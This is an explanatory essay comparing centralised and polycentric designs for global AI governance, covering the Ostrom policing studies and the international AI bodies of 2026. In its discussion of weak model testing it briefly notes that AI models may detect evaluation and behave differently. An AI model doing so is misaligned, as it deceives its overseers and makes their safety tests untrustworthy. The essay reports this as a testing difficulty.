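# Centralised and polycentric designs for the global governance of AI

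## What global AI governance has to do

Global AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and practices through which governments, companies and other groups try to steer artificial intelligence across national borders. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many governments, companies and scholars accept that some of this work has to happen internationally, but they disagree about whether it should be done by one world authority or by several separate bodies that keep track of one another. These options are hard to judge without knowing what the work consists of and what legal tools states have for it.

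### Why the problem crosses borders

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that runs on specialised chips. Some companies keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, so a user in Nairobi can query a model that runs in Virginia. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is a group of 40 scientists and other experts that works under a United Nations mandate. Its preliminary report points out that developers who publish weights can no longer monitor how people use the model, step in when they misuse it, or revoke their access. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model further. Access that can't be revoked appeals to countries that worry about depending on foreign suppliers, but it also means that a regulator who permits a release in one country has in effect permitted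 it everywhere.

Chips cross borders too, but the panel reports that a single company holds 80% or more of the world market at several steps of their supply chain. ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, and NVIDIA in the United States designs them. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports that the United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. A few governments can therefore limit other countries' access to AI hardware. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict sales of certain AI chips and chip-making equipment to China.

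AI's harms can also cross borders. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, observe that AI can help people design dangerous chemicals or write malicious code, and that these people need not live in the same country as the developer or the victims. Accidents with widely used systems could spread between countries too. Ho and colleagues infer that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it. They also argue that each government has a reason to regulate its own developers lightly, because a lead in AI brings a state large geopolitical benefits. This incentive argument applies to every frontier model, while the argument about cross-border harm looks strongest for models with public weights, since a government can at least try to block a foreign service that runs on someone else's servers.

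There are few leading AI developers. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13, according to the panel. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", so frontier development is probably more concentrated. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models, so they make many of the decisions about safeguards and about when a model is safe enough to release. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, and the panel cites a United Nations count of 118 countries that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

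Because frontier AI development is so concentrated, an agreement among two governments and a few firms would cover most of it, whereas a climate agreement needs far more parties. But those governments and firms would also lose the most from limits, and everyone else bears part of the risk with very little leverage over them.

### Six functions

Researchers have divided up the work in different ways. Ho and colleagues list eight functions. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that the Secretary-General convened in 2023, listed seven in its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), and broke them into fifteen smaller ones. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals for new bodies under seven models. The lists overlap heavily, and six functions cover most of what is in them:

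1. Assess the science, which means establishing what AI can do, what risks it poses and where experts disagree. In July 2026, for example, the UN panel gave governments its preliminary report days before a meeting on AI governance in Geneva.
2. Set standards for how developers build, test and release models. An international standard could specify which tests for help with biological weapons a developer must run before releasing a model.
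3. Test and verify, which means examining models and checking by agreed means that a company or state does what it has promised. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and compare the total with the operator's declaration.
4. Enforce the rules by attaching a cost to breaking them. States that make advanced chips could stop selling them to a country that trains models above an agreed limit.
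5. Respond to incidents by noticing them, warning others and containing the damage. If criminals used a new model to break into hospital networks in one country, its government could alert the others within hours.
6. Share benefits with countries that do not build frontier AI. An international fund could pay for the computing time a health ministry needs to adapt a model to local languages.

The list leaves out political consensus-building, which all six need, and the idea that several states might develop frontier AI jointly.

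Some of this work is already being done, but unevenly. Scientific assessment comes from at least two sources, the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies) nominated advisers. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel. Testing is much weaker. According to the UN panel, developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. In medicines and aviation, independent third parties do this work. AI models, unlike aircraft, may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Export controls show that the means of enforcement exist, but states use them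 to pursue their own policies, not to enforce international rules.

These functions depend on one another. Inspectors cannot check compliance until a standard exists, and governments are unlikely to accept a burdensome standard while they still disagree about the danger. The Advisory Body's timetable roughly followed this order, estimating that scientific assessment might take 6 to 12 months to set up, standard-setting and access to benefits 12 to 24 months, and enforcement, verification and emergency response more than 36 months. The first estimate has already proved optimistic. The General Assembly created the scientific panel only in 2025, and the preliminary report came out about two and a half years after the Advisory Body made its estimate.

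If each step must finish before the next starts, action may come too late. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may not get it in time. This is a reason to start early on the functions that take a long time, even while the science is unsettled.

### What states can agree to, and what binds them

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty, roughly, as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. The document's title doesn't matter, so a "protocol" or "charter" can also be a treaty. After signing a treaty, states commonly accept its obligations through a further formal act called ratification, which in many countries requires the legislature's approval.

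An intergovernmental organisation, such as the World Trade Organization, is a standing body of member states, usually founded by a treaty. Looser groupings such as the G7, seven large industrial democracies, meet and issue statements without a founding treaty. A secretariat is the permanent staff of an organisation or a treaty. It prepares meetings, collects reports and gives advice, but it normally cannot make rules for states. A regime is broader than any of these. It consists of the principles, rules and decision procedures, written or unwritten, that states and other actors expect one another to follow on an issue.

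The nuclear non-proliferation regime illustrates how these terms fit together. It consists of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the expectations that have grown up around them. The IAEA, founded in 1957, is an intergovernmental organisation that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and watches for violations of the treaty. Its staff in Vienna are its secretariat.

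In a non-binding agreement, states or companies declare what they intend to do without taking on a legal duty to do it. Lawyers call such agreements "soft law", and the OECD's AI Principles are an example. A government that ignores soft law risks little more than its reputation, but soft law is easier to agree on and revise than binding law, and a legislature can later make it binding. At a press briefing in June 2023, transcribed in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, António Guterres favoured binding law, which only states can make, for red lines such as a ban on autonomous weapons. He preferred codes of conduct and other soft law where the technology moves quickly, because norms set today "will probably be outdated tomorrow".

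There is no world legislature, so a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty generally creates no obligations for a ["third State"](), meaning a state outside the treaty, without its consent. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its duties do not bind them. Customary international law is a partial exception. It consists of practices that states have followed consistently in the belief that they must, and it binds even states that signed nothing. Many international lawyers argue that existing law on human rights and armed conflict already covers AI. They may be right, but it would be difficult to derive a duty to test a model before release from such broad principles.

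The United States and China each host much of the frontier AI industry, and either could stay outside a new institution and not be bound by its rules. Treaties also place duties on states, whereas private firms build nearly all frontier models. A treaty rule therefore affects a company in California only if the United States puts it into domestic law or the company chooses to follow it.

### One body or several

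A centralised design gives one body authority over an issue, while a polycentric design leaves decisions with several independent centres that take account of one another under some shared rules. The list of six functions does not settle whether one body or several should perform them, or whether the answer differs by function. Ho and colleagues sort their functions into four institutions but say that other groupings are possible, and the Advisory Body wrote that either individual institutions or a network could perform its seven functions.

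The best degree of centralisation may vary by function. A scientific panel depends on a reputation for neutrality, which it might lose if it also had to punish governments. Standards and inspection may benefit from being close together, because inspectors learn which rules work in practice. A more basic objection is that AI may not be a single subject, since a medical scanner has little in common with an autonomous weapon. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, take this objection seriously but do not think it decisive. They reply that countries run energy and environment ministries with equally blurred boundaries, and that a central body could limit itself to a linked subset of issues, such as high-risk uses or large-scale computing hardware.

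The question first came up over the mildest of the functions, sharing and assessing research. In June 2018, Canada and France called for an international study group to share and analyse research on AI in the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018). The proposal soon became an International Panel on AI. Under the mandate that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request but have no power to make rules. According to WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, it was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

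The G7 rejected even this plan in 2019, with the United States as the only member holding out, and talks moved to the OECD. Biometric Update's *U.S. pushes back against international AI regulation efforts* quotes Lynne Parker, then the US deputy chief technology officer, who feared that the group "could be too heavy-handed", although its guidance would not have been binding. The United States joined in May 2020, when the body launched as the Global Partnership on AI, nearly two years after it was first announced. Manufacturing Business Technology's *US Joins International AI Panel* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, explained the decision by saying that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's uses of technology. Judging by that explanation, rivalry with China did more to change the American position than any new enthusiasm for international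 oversight.

Cihon and colleagues published their comparison the same year. Other writers had already called for central agencies or looser coordinating committees, but Cihon and colleagues wrote that nobody had examined what the history of other international regimes suggested. They concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that a badly designed one might be worse than a set of separate institutions. In the meantime, they recommended that someone monitor whether the existing institutions were organising themselves.

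The question reached heads of government after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In May 2023 OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed "something like an IAEA" for efforts above a threshold of capability or computing power, with authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The company wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. Three weeks later Guterres said that he would favour an agency on that model, adding that "only Member States can create it". Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023) reported that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, also backed the idea.

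The agency's functions were less clear. IISD's *Security Council Debates AI's Impacts on Peace, Sustainable Development* summarises a July 2023 debate at which Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN entity and named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the IPCC. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, the aviation body sets standards for air travel, and the IPCC reviews research but has no inspectors and sets no rules. Two governments could therefore both support "an AI agency" in 2023 and have quite different functions in mind.

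The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which Guterres then convened, declined to propose any single model in its interim report. Its final report, *Governing AI for humanity* (2024), urged a "distributed architecture". The report made separate proposals for a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a network for building skills and a global fund, with an office in the UN Secretariat to keep them coherent. It left open whether to create an international AI agency.

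## What "centralised" and "polycentric" mean

The UN Advisory Body's "distributed architecture" had five separate parts and one office to keep them coherent. Whether such a plan counts as centralised depends on what one measures. Cihon and colleagues treat centralisation as a matter of degree, which increases as more of the coordination, oversight and regulation of an issue moves under a single global institution. They consider trade highly but not entirely centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), and environmental governance much less centralised.

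A single scale can mislead, because a body may have great authority over one task and none over another. It is more useful to ask five questions:

- Who makes the rules?
- Who checks whether the parties follow them?
- Who makes violators pay a price?
- Who funds the work?
- If two bodies' rules conflict, do one body's rules override the other's?

The nuclear non-proliferation regime is highly centralised in checking compliance, which IAEA inspectors do, but much less centralised in its other functions. States wrote the treaty, and only states can amend it. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but any sanctions come from the Council or individual governments. Member states pay for the inspections, and a separate group of exporting countries writes its own rules on nuclear sales, which the IAEA cannot override. Someone who wants "an IAEA for AI" is therefore asking for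 a central inspector, not necessarily a central rule-maker or enforcer. OpenAI's 2023 proposal went further than the IAEA model because it would have let the agency restrict the deployment of AI systems.

In *Polycentricity*, the political scientist Vincent Ostrom (1972) called a system "monocentric" if one office has the final power to make, enforce and change the law, and a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. In a polycentric system, many officials and bodies hold limited and fairly autonomous shares of those powers. He added that a mostly monocentric system can contain polycentric elements, and vice versa. No international organisation is monocentric in his sense. Even a strong AI agency would have to work among sovereign states with their own armies and courts, so the practical dispute is over which of the five tasks to centralise, and how far.

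### From city police to the climate

The idea of polycentric governance came out of an argument about American cities. In the 1950s a typical metropolitan area had dozens of towns, counties and special districts, and reformers who found this chaotic wanted to merge them into larger units. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called the reformers' ideal of a single dominant government "Gargantua" and the existing pattern "polycentric", meaning that it had "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". They left open whether any particular pattern worked, but argued that it could function as a coherent system if the governments took account of one another when competing, signed contracts, cooperated, or took their conflicts to a central mechanism such as a court. A polycentric system, as they originally defined it, could therefore include a central part.

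Some critics dismissed the 1961 article as a market model applied to government, and others as a defence of the status quo. Vincent Ostrom rejected both readings in 1972 and restated the conditions under which he expected a polycentric system to be efficient. Each public service needs a government about as large as the area the service affects, so a town can run its own street lights but can't manage regional air pollution. Governments also need ways to carry out joint projects and somewhere to settle their disputes. Ostrom conceded that the article's neglect of shared rules was a serious gap. Michael Polanyi, whom he credited with first using the word "polycentricity", had described a system whose members act independently but adjust to one another within a general system of rules.

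Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and a political scientist at Indiana University, later tested whether larger police departments gave better service at lower cost, as the reformers expected. *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) summarises the studies. In Indianapolis, the researchers chose three independent towns with 18 to 25 officers each and paired each town with an adjacent neighbourhood that the city's force of more than 1,100 officers patrolled. The pairs had similar housing, incomes and living conditions. The researchers surveyed residents instead of relying on police records, because departments count crimes differently and may change how they count when they know they are being evaluated.

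The city force did no better than the small ones on any measure. City residents were more often victims of crime, got help less often and waited longer for it. The evidence on cost was less clear. The towns spent $12.76 per person, while the city spent an estimated $10.72 in the matched neighbourhoods. Other researchers repeated the study in Grand Rapids and Nashville and also found that small departments did better. In Grand Rapids, the small departments also cost less. In Chicago, the city spent about 14 times as much per person on policing in poor Black neighbourhoods as two poor Black villages nearby did, but residents of the city neighbourhoods reported no better experiences with the police.

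A larger study of 44 neighbourhoods around St. Louis had more mixed results. Areas with the smallest forces, of ten officers or fewer, tended to have the fewest victims. Medium-sized forces did best on help and speed of response. In 79% of their neighbourhoods, scores for rapid response were above average, compared with 33% for the smallest forces and 9% for the largest. Residents served by the largest forces were least likely to know someone the police had mistreated. An earlier reanalysis of a national survey also gave the reformers some support, because having fewer departments was linked to lower costs under one way of counting them.

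The group then mapped the whole system in *Policing Metropolitan America* (Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker, 1977), which covered 1,454 agencies in 80 metropolitan areas and found little duplication. Agencies that patrolled the same area usually divided it by time of day, type of road or type of person served, and about nine in ten patrol agencies gave or received emergency help across boundaries. The study warned against concluding that small departments protect people better, since nobody had yet shown what extra patrols achieve.

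*Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture (Ostrom, 2010), reports the police finding most relevant to institutional design. Metropolitan areas with many separate patrol forces were more efficient, and so were areas where only a few agencies supplied radio communications and crime laboratories. Laboratories are expensive and can serve a whole region, whereas patrol depends on knowing a neighbourhood. The evidence therefore favours dividing work by function more than it favours small units.

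It is also weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would be, because matched neighbourhoods can still differ in ways that the researchers didn't measure, and families choose where to live. According to *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016), the Ostrom group's findings supported community policing, but later research suggests that its widespread adoption was generally ineffective. The paper attributes this to strategic behaviour among federal, state and local agencies. If that is right, overlapping levels of government can make a policy less effective as well as more effective.

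Elinor Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, applied the argument to climate change. She argued that many small and medium-sized groups cooperate without an outside authority, although the standard theory predicts that nobody will make costly emission cuts unless one forces them to. She added that a city or household that cuts emissions often benefits directly, for example through lower energy bills or cleaner air. By 2010 more than a thousand American mayors had pledged cuts, ten states had formed a carbon market, and the European Union ran a much larger one. She acknowledged that these efforts had not yet greatly reduced global emissions.

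Ostrom also listed five problems with polycentric systems. Factories may move to places with looser rules, which economists call leakage. Inconsistent policies make it harder to sell clean technology across regions. Unqualified consultants certify projects. Some participants game the rules. For example, some firms appear to have produced a greenhouse gas called HFC-23 mainly to earn credits for destroying it, because those credits were worth almost twice as much as the refrigerant they sold. Others contribute nothing and enjoy the benefits. Ostrom wrote that polycentric systems were no panacea and that the world still needed a climate treaty, but she objected to waiting for the treaty before doing anything else.

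### What counts as polycentric

Later scholars made the shared rules part of the definition. Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, describe many decision centres with limited, autonomous powers under an overarching set of rules. Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, add that the centres can sit in nested tiers, from local to global. Combining these accounts with the Ostroms' gives four conditions. Each centre can make real decisions without permission, adjusts to what the others do, accepts some common rules, and can observe whether the others follow them. Not every definition includes the fourth condition, monitoring, but Elinor Ostrom treats mutual monitoring as one of the mechanisms that give polycentric systems their advantages. A system without it might therefore count as polycentric but work badly.

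Polycentric arrangements are easily confused with decentralised, fragmented and networked ones. Suppose that five laboratories in five countries test AI models. If they are branches of a world agency that can close them or reverse their decisions, the arrangement is decentralised but not polycentric, because the agency has only delegated its authority. If five governments run them under different rules, the arrangement is fragmented, even if they read one another's results. If the laboratories exchange staff and data, they form a network, but a network is a pattern of contact that branches of a single agency can also have. The arrangement becomes polycentric when each government decides for itself which models to allow, all five accept a common testing method, each takes the others' results into account, and each can check how the others tested. *Polycentricity and the Theory of Order* likewise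 holds that not every decentralised system is polycentric, because the centres also need a set of rules that makes them function together.

A "regime complex" is a set of institutions, regardless of how well they cooperate. Kal Raustiala and David Victor applied the term in 2004 to the overlapping international rules on plant genetic resources, such as seeds. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, notes that the original concept involved no obvious hierarchy among the institutions, though scholars later disputed whether the definition needs this. Cihon and colleagues require three or more regimes on a common issue, with overlapping members and interactions that may cause problems. A regime complex is only fragmented unless its institutions adjust to one another under shared rules, in which case it can be polycentric.

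### Trade, internet names and federal states

World trade is the usual example of centralisation, and its rules are highly centralised. Under the WTO's most-favoured-nation principle, a member must generally treat all other members equally. But the members negotiate the rules themselves, and the WTO's staff cannot impose new ones. Panels judge disputes, although the appeals stage has not worked since 2019. A government that wins a case must enforce the ruling itself, typically by raising tariffs on the loser. The members are also independent centres that watch and respond to one another under common rules. World trade therefore meets the definition of polycentric governance despite its centralised rules, so the two terms are not strict opposites.

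Internet naming is centralised only at the top, where ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates the master list of who runs each ending, such as .com or .ke. Everyone has to use the same list, because otherwise the same address could lead to different websites. Hundreds of operators manage the endings, and the operators of national endings such as .ke largely set their own policies. The rest of internet governance is even more dispersed. Cihon and colleagues describe separate venues for technical standards, cybercrime, human rights and warfare, along with the UN's Internet Governance Forum, which can discuss all of these but has no mandate to negotiate agreements. A small central function can therefore support a large dispersed system, at least where everyone needs the same technical answer.

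A federal state comes closest to the textbook case, and *Governing Complexity* (2017) lists the states of a federation among its examples of polycentricity. American states have their own powers under the constitution, which Congress did not grant and cannot simply take back. Wagner (2005) describes federalism in Vincent Ostrom's work as a compound republic, not merely a form of administrative decentralisation. Yet federal law overrides state law wherever the constitution gives the federal government authority, and federal courts settle the conflicts. The polycentric system that the Ostroms knew best thus had a strong centre for resolving disputes. In international politics, powerful countries can often refuse the jurisdiction of courts or ignore their judgments.

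### Six considerations and a monitoring test

Cihon and colleagues compared centralised and polycentric designs on six considerations. One is the breadth and depth of an agreement, meaning how many states join it and how much it requires of them. Another is forum shopping, which means choosing, leaving or creating an institution because it is likely to give the result one wants.

| Consideration | Which design it favours | Historical example |
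|---|---|---|
| Political power | Centralised | Fear of clashing with WTO rules led negotiators to keep trade measures out of environmental treaties |
| Efficiency and participation | Centralised | Hundreds of environmental agreements multiply the costs of travel, reporting and staff |
| Slowness and brittleness | Decentralised | 19 countries agreed tariff cuts in 8 months in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months in the round that began in 1986 |
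| Breadth and depth | Decentralised | Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote |
| Forum shopping | Depends on the design | Rich countries moved intellectual property talks to venues they preferred, but campaigners also left a stalled forum and won a ban on landmines |
| Policy coordination | Depends on the design | Many separate trade treaties eventually merged into the WTO, after decades of forum shopping and inaction |

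The even split, with two considerations on each side and two undecided, means little because Cihon and colleagues assign no weights. A government that fears an AI catastrophe within five years should care more about slowness than about travel costs. Some of the examples also have other explanations. The later tariff talks may have taken longer because 125 governments had to agree, more than six times as many as in the earlier talks. And the WTO had American support, so its power may really have been American power, as Cihon and colleagues point out.

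Cihon and colleagues warn mainly against locking in a bad central body. It can survive for decades, achieving little and blocking better efforts. If it fails publicly, it can discredit better proposals that come later. Early choices also spread from one institution to another. The Kyoto Protocol on climate borrowed its targets and timetables from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which had drawn on an earlier treaty on air pollution. Cihon and colleagues think states could reduce the danger through careful design, such as scheduling regular renegotiation, building the institution in modules, or giving its rules an expiry date.

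Cihon and colleagues expected fragmentation to last for some time, so they proposed monitoring whether the rules and principles of different bodies contradict one another, whether the bodies take steps to complement one another, for example through joint projects, and whether they fill gaps in governance without being told to. Researchers could survey officials and experts, map which institutions cite which, and use software to look for contradictions between official texts. The OECD or the board that coordinates UN agencies could then review the results regularly. The proposal would be more useful if it specified how much conflict, or how many unfilled gaps, would justify a central body. Without such a threshold, two governments could draw opposite conclusions from the same results. *Fragmentation and the Future*, a journal version of the argument, applied the considerations to the possible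 development of AI that matches human abilities across the board and reached the same conclusions.

A more fundamental doubt is whether structure matters as much as the framework assumes. Cihon and colleagues concede that the problem may be geopolitical, in which case a new institution could just add complexity. In his review of a later book by Matthijs Maas, one of Cihon's co-authors, Chesterman argues that the firms that build frontier models and the states that control markets and chips may have little incentive to work towards a common end. Institutional design probably can't make these actors want to cooperate, but it still affects what they can do together once they want to.

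### From neighbouring towns to rival powers

The evidence for polycentric governance comes mostly from towns, water users and villages, and it may not carry over to the United States and China. The suburbs of Indianapolis shared a legal system with the city and did not have to worry that a neighbour would use a better police force to dominate them. Residents who disliked their town's services could move away, and a town could drop a contractor that performed badly. Elinor Ostrom's own research strengthens this objection. She found that lasting cooperation depends on trust, a reputation for returning favours, and the belief that most others are complying. Rival powers that keep their most capable AI models secret lack much of this.

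In the climate paper, Elinor Ostrom herself asked whether polycentric systems were relevant to global problems. Scholars had once assumed that only the largest unit could provide public services in a metropolitan area, but research showed that small and medium-sized units were necessary too. Some scholars now made the same assumption about global problems, and she thought the earlier mistake was a reason to rethink it. She added that decisions at every level cause climate change, so even a perfect treaty would depend on cities, firms and households to carry it out. She also argued that governments unconvinced of the need for cuts would try to free ride under a treaty too.

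This reply refutes the view that only a global authority can do anything useful. It doesn't show that rival powers will cooperate without one, and Ostrom didn't claim that it did. The analogy with climate is also imperfect. Emission cuts add up, so a tonne of carbon that California avoids helps regardless of what China does. Some AI measures work the same way, such as a hospital network's defences against cyberattack. But careful safety tests by nine developers offer much less protection if a tenth publishes a dangerous model untested.

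Frontier AI has one of the features that Ostrom associated with cooperation, since the main parties are few and know who the others are. But they mostly lack a way to see whether the others are keeping their promises. Neighbours can often see this for themselves, but rival powers would need agreed means of verification, as much under a polycentric design as under a centralised one.

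## The international AI bodies that exist in late 2026

More than a hundred international institutions deal with AI, and none has authority over the others. The count comes from an inventory by Johannes Geith, a political scientist at Stockholm University, and two colleagues, as summarised in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026). The eight bodies and processes below are among the most prominent.

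| Body | Members | Legal force | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Advice only | Assesses evidence on what AI can do and what it risks |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members; companies and other groups also attend | None | Yearly discussion of AI governance |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 signatory states | Treaty, probably not yet in force | AI training and access for developing countries; coordination of rules and standards |
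| Council of Europe convention on AI | Signatories include the EU, Canada and Japan | Binding on parties once in force | Commits parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| OECD AI Principles | Mostly rich democracies | Non-binding | General principles for governments and developers |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Seven large democracies | Voluntary | Code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI |
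| AI summits | Vary with the host | Political declarations | Leaders and companies announce shared aims |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Founded by nine countries and the EU | None | Government testers compare methods and run joint tests |

### Science and discussion at the United Nations

The UN keeps scientific assessment separate from political negotiation. In August 2025, the General Assembly created both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in one resolution. The panel is explicitly non-political but must present its findings at every Dialogue, as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains.

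The panel's members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026, according to the United Nations' *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. They published their preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the first Dialogue opened. It covers seven areas, including technical progress, the economy, security, human rights and child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes co-chair Yoshua Bengio as warning that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or because of malicious users. The panel has since begun publishing shorter briefs on single themes.

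The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states and calls it the first universal forum on AI governance with a General Assembly mandate. Governments disagreed about the basis for AI governance. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted it to rest on international human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did the statements of Türkiye and Japan. These omissions are weak evidence of opposition, since the speeches were short and Japan had signed the Council of Europe's human rights convention on AI in 2025.

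The statements also contained very little about where governments should deal with AI's risks to peace and security. Access to AI technology was a much easier subject and, according to EJIL: Talk!, the one recurring theme that could produce real commitments.

In a summary published in September, the co-chairs acknowledged that governments had not settled what AI governance should cover, what should come first or which institutions should do the work. The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its new co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of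 the Aegean, argues that neither UN process can lead to binding law, and adds that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

### Rules, codes and tests

Most of the written rules come from Europe and from groups of rich democracies. The strictest are in the EU's AI Act of 2024, which is binding but is the law of only one region. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can join, and Canada, Israel and Japan have signed.

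The Council of Europe's convention on AI has been slow to take effect. It needs five ratifications and then a waiting period of at least three months, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, records that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. Magliveras wrote in late August that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and none had ratified. Both can be right, because the EU is not a state. If they are, the convention could not have entered into force before December 2026.

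The OECD's principles (2019, revised in 2024) and the G7's code of conduct (2023) are soft law, and many of the same governments back both. The AI summits are looser still. Britain hosted the first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have hosted since. Each host sets the theme, which has changed over time. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, France held an AI Action Summit in 2025, and India held an AI Impact Summit in 2026.

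The network of AI safety institutes links government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name. It has no power to make a company submit a model or to stop a release. Any such power would have to come from a member's national law.

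### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries among them, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, notes that the United States, every EU member, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India stayed away.

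CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), a Chinese state media report, names eight more states that signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November.

The signed WAICO agreement takes effect only after three ratifications. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November. The foreign ministry said that China was the first state to do so and was still working to get the organisation running. No second ratification had become public by early December, so WAICO probably did not yet exist as a legal body, although its founders already called themselves members.

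According to Magliveras's article-by-article review, the agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. Its functions include matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, training people, encouraging open-source development, and aligning members' rules and technical standards. Magliveras lists no power to inspect data centres or penalise members. Any state may apply, with no test of values or political system, but the Council, on which all members sit, must approve each application.

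The Council is supposed to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend for the meeting to be valid. If all 38 signatories ratified, 26 could hold a valid meeting, and 18 votes would be enough for a decision even if all 26 voted. With the minimum of three members, two could hold a valid meeting. Magliveras writes that a single vote could then carry a decision, but this is true only if the other member abstains, since two-thirds of two votes rounds up to two. His broader concern holds either way. If few states follow China in ratifying, the body could start out as an arrangement between two or three governments, despite having "World" in its name.

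Members will pay yearly contributions based on the classes that the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, uses for its members. WAICO may also take money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort its aims.

Observers disagree about what WAICO will become, and CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) collects several of their views. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, expects WAICO to make China's state-centred approach to AI seem normal, partly by training officials and bringing governments together. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a think tank in Slovakia, thinks it mostly brings AI projects that China already runs with individual developing countries under one institution. The first concrete plans, which include training courses, regional cooperation centres and a weather-warning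 system, fit her reading better. They are also consistent with Caster's, because he expects WAICO to work partly through training.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Hárs notes that Guterres did not endorse the organization.

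### What the mapping studies found

Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* tracks international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024 and describes the field by its scale, diversity, density and hierarchy. These are roughly how many institutions there are, how much they differ, how much they overlap, and whether any outranks the rest. Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred institutions for the larger inventory. According to Guey and colleagues, its main findings are that the field has no hierarchy, is heavily concentrated in Europe, and has only a weak division of labour.

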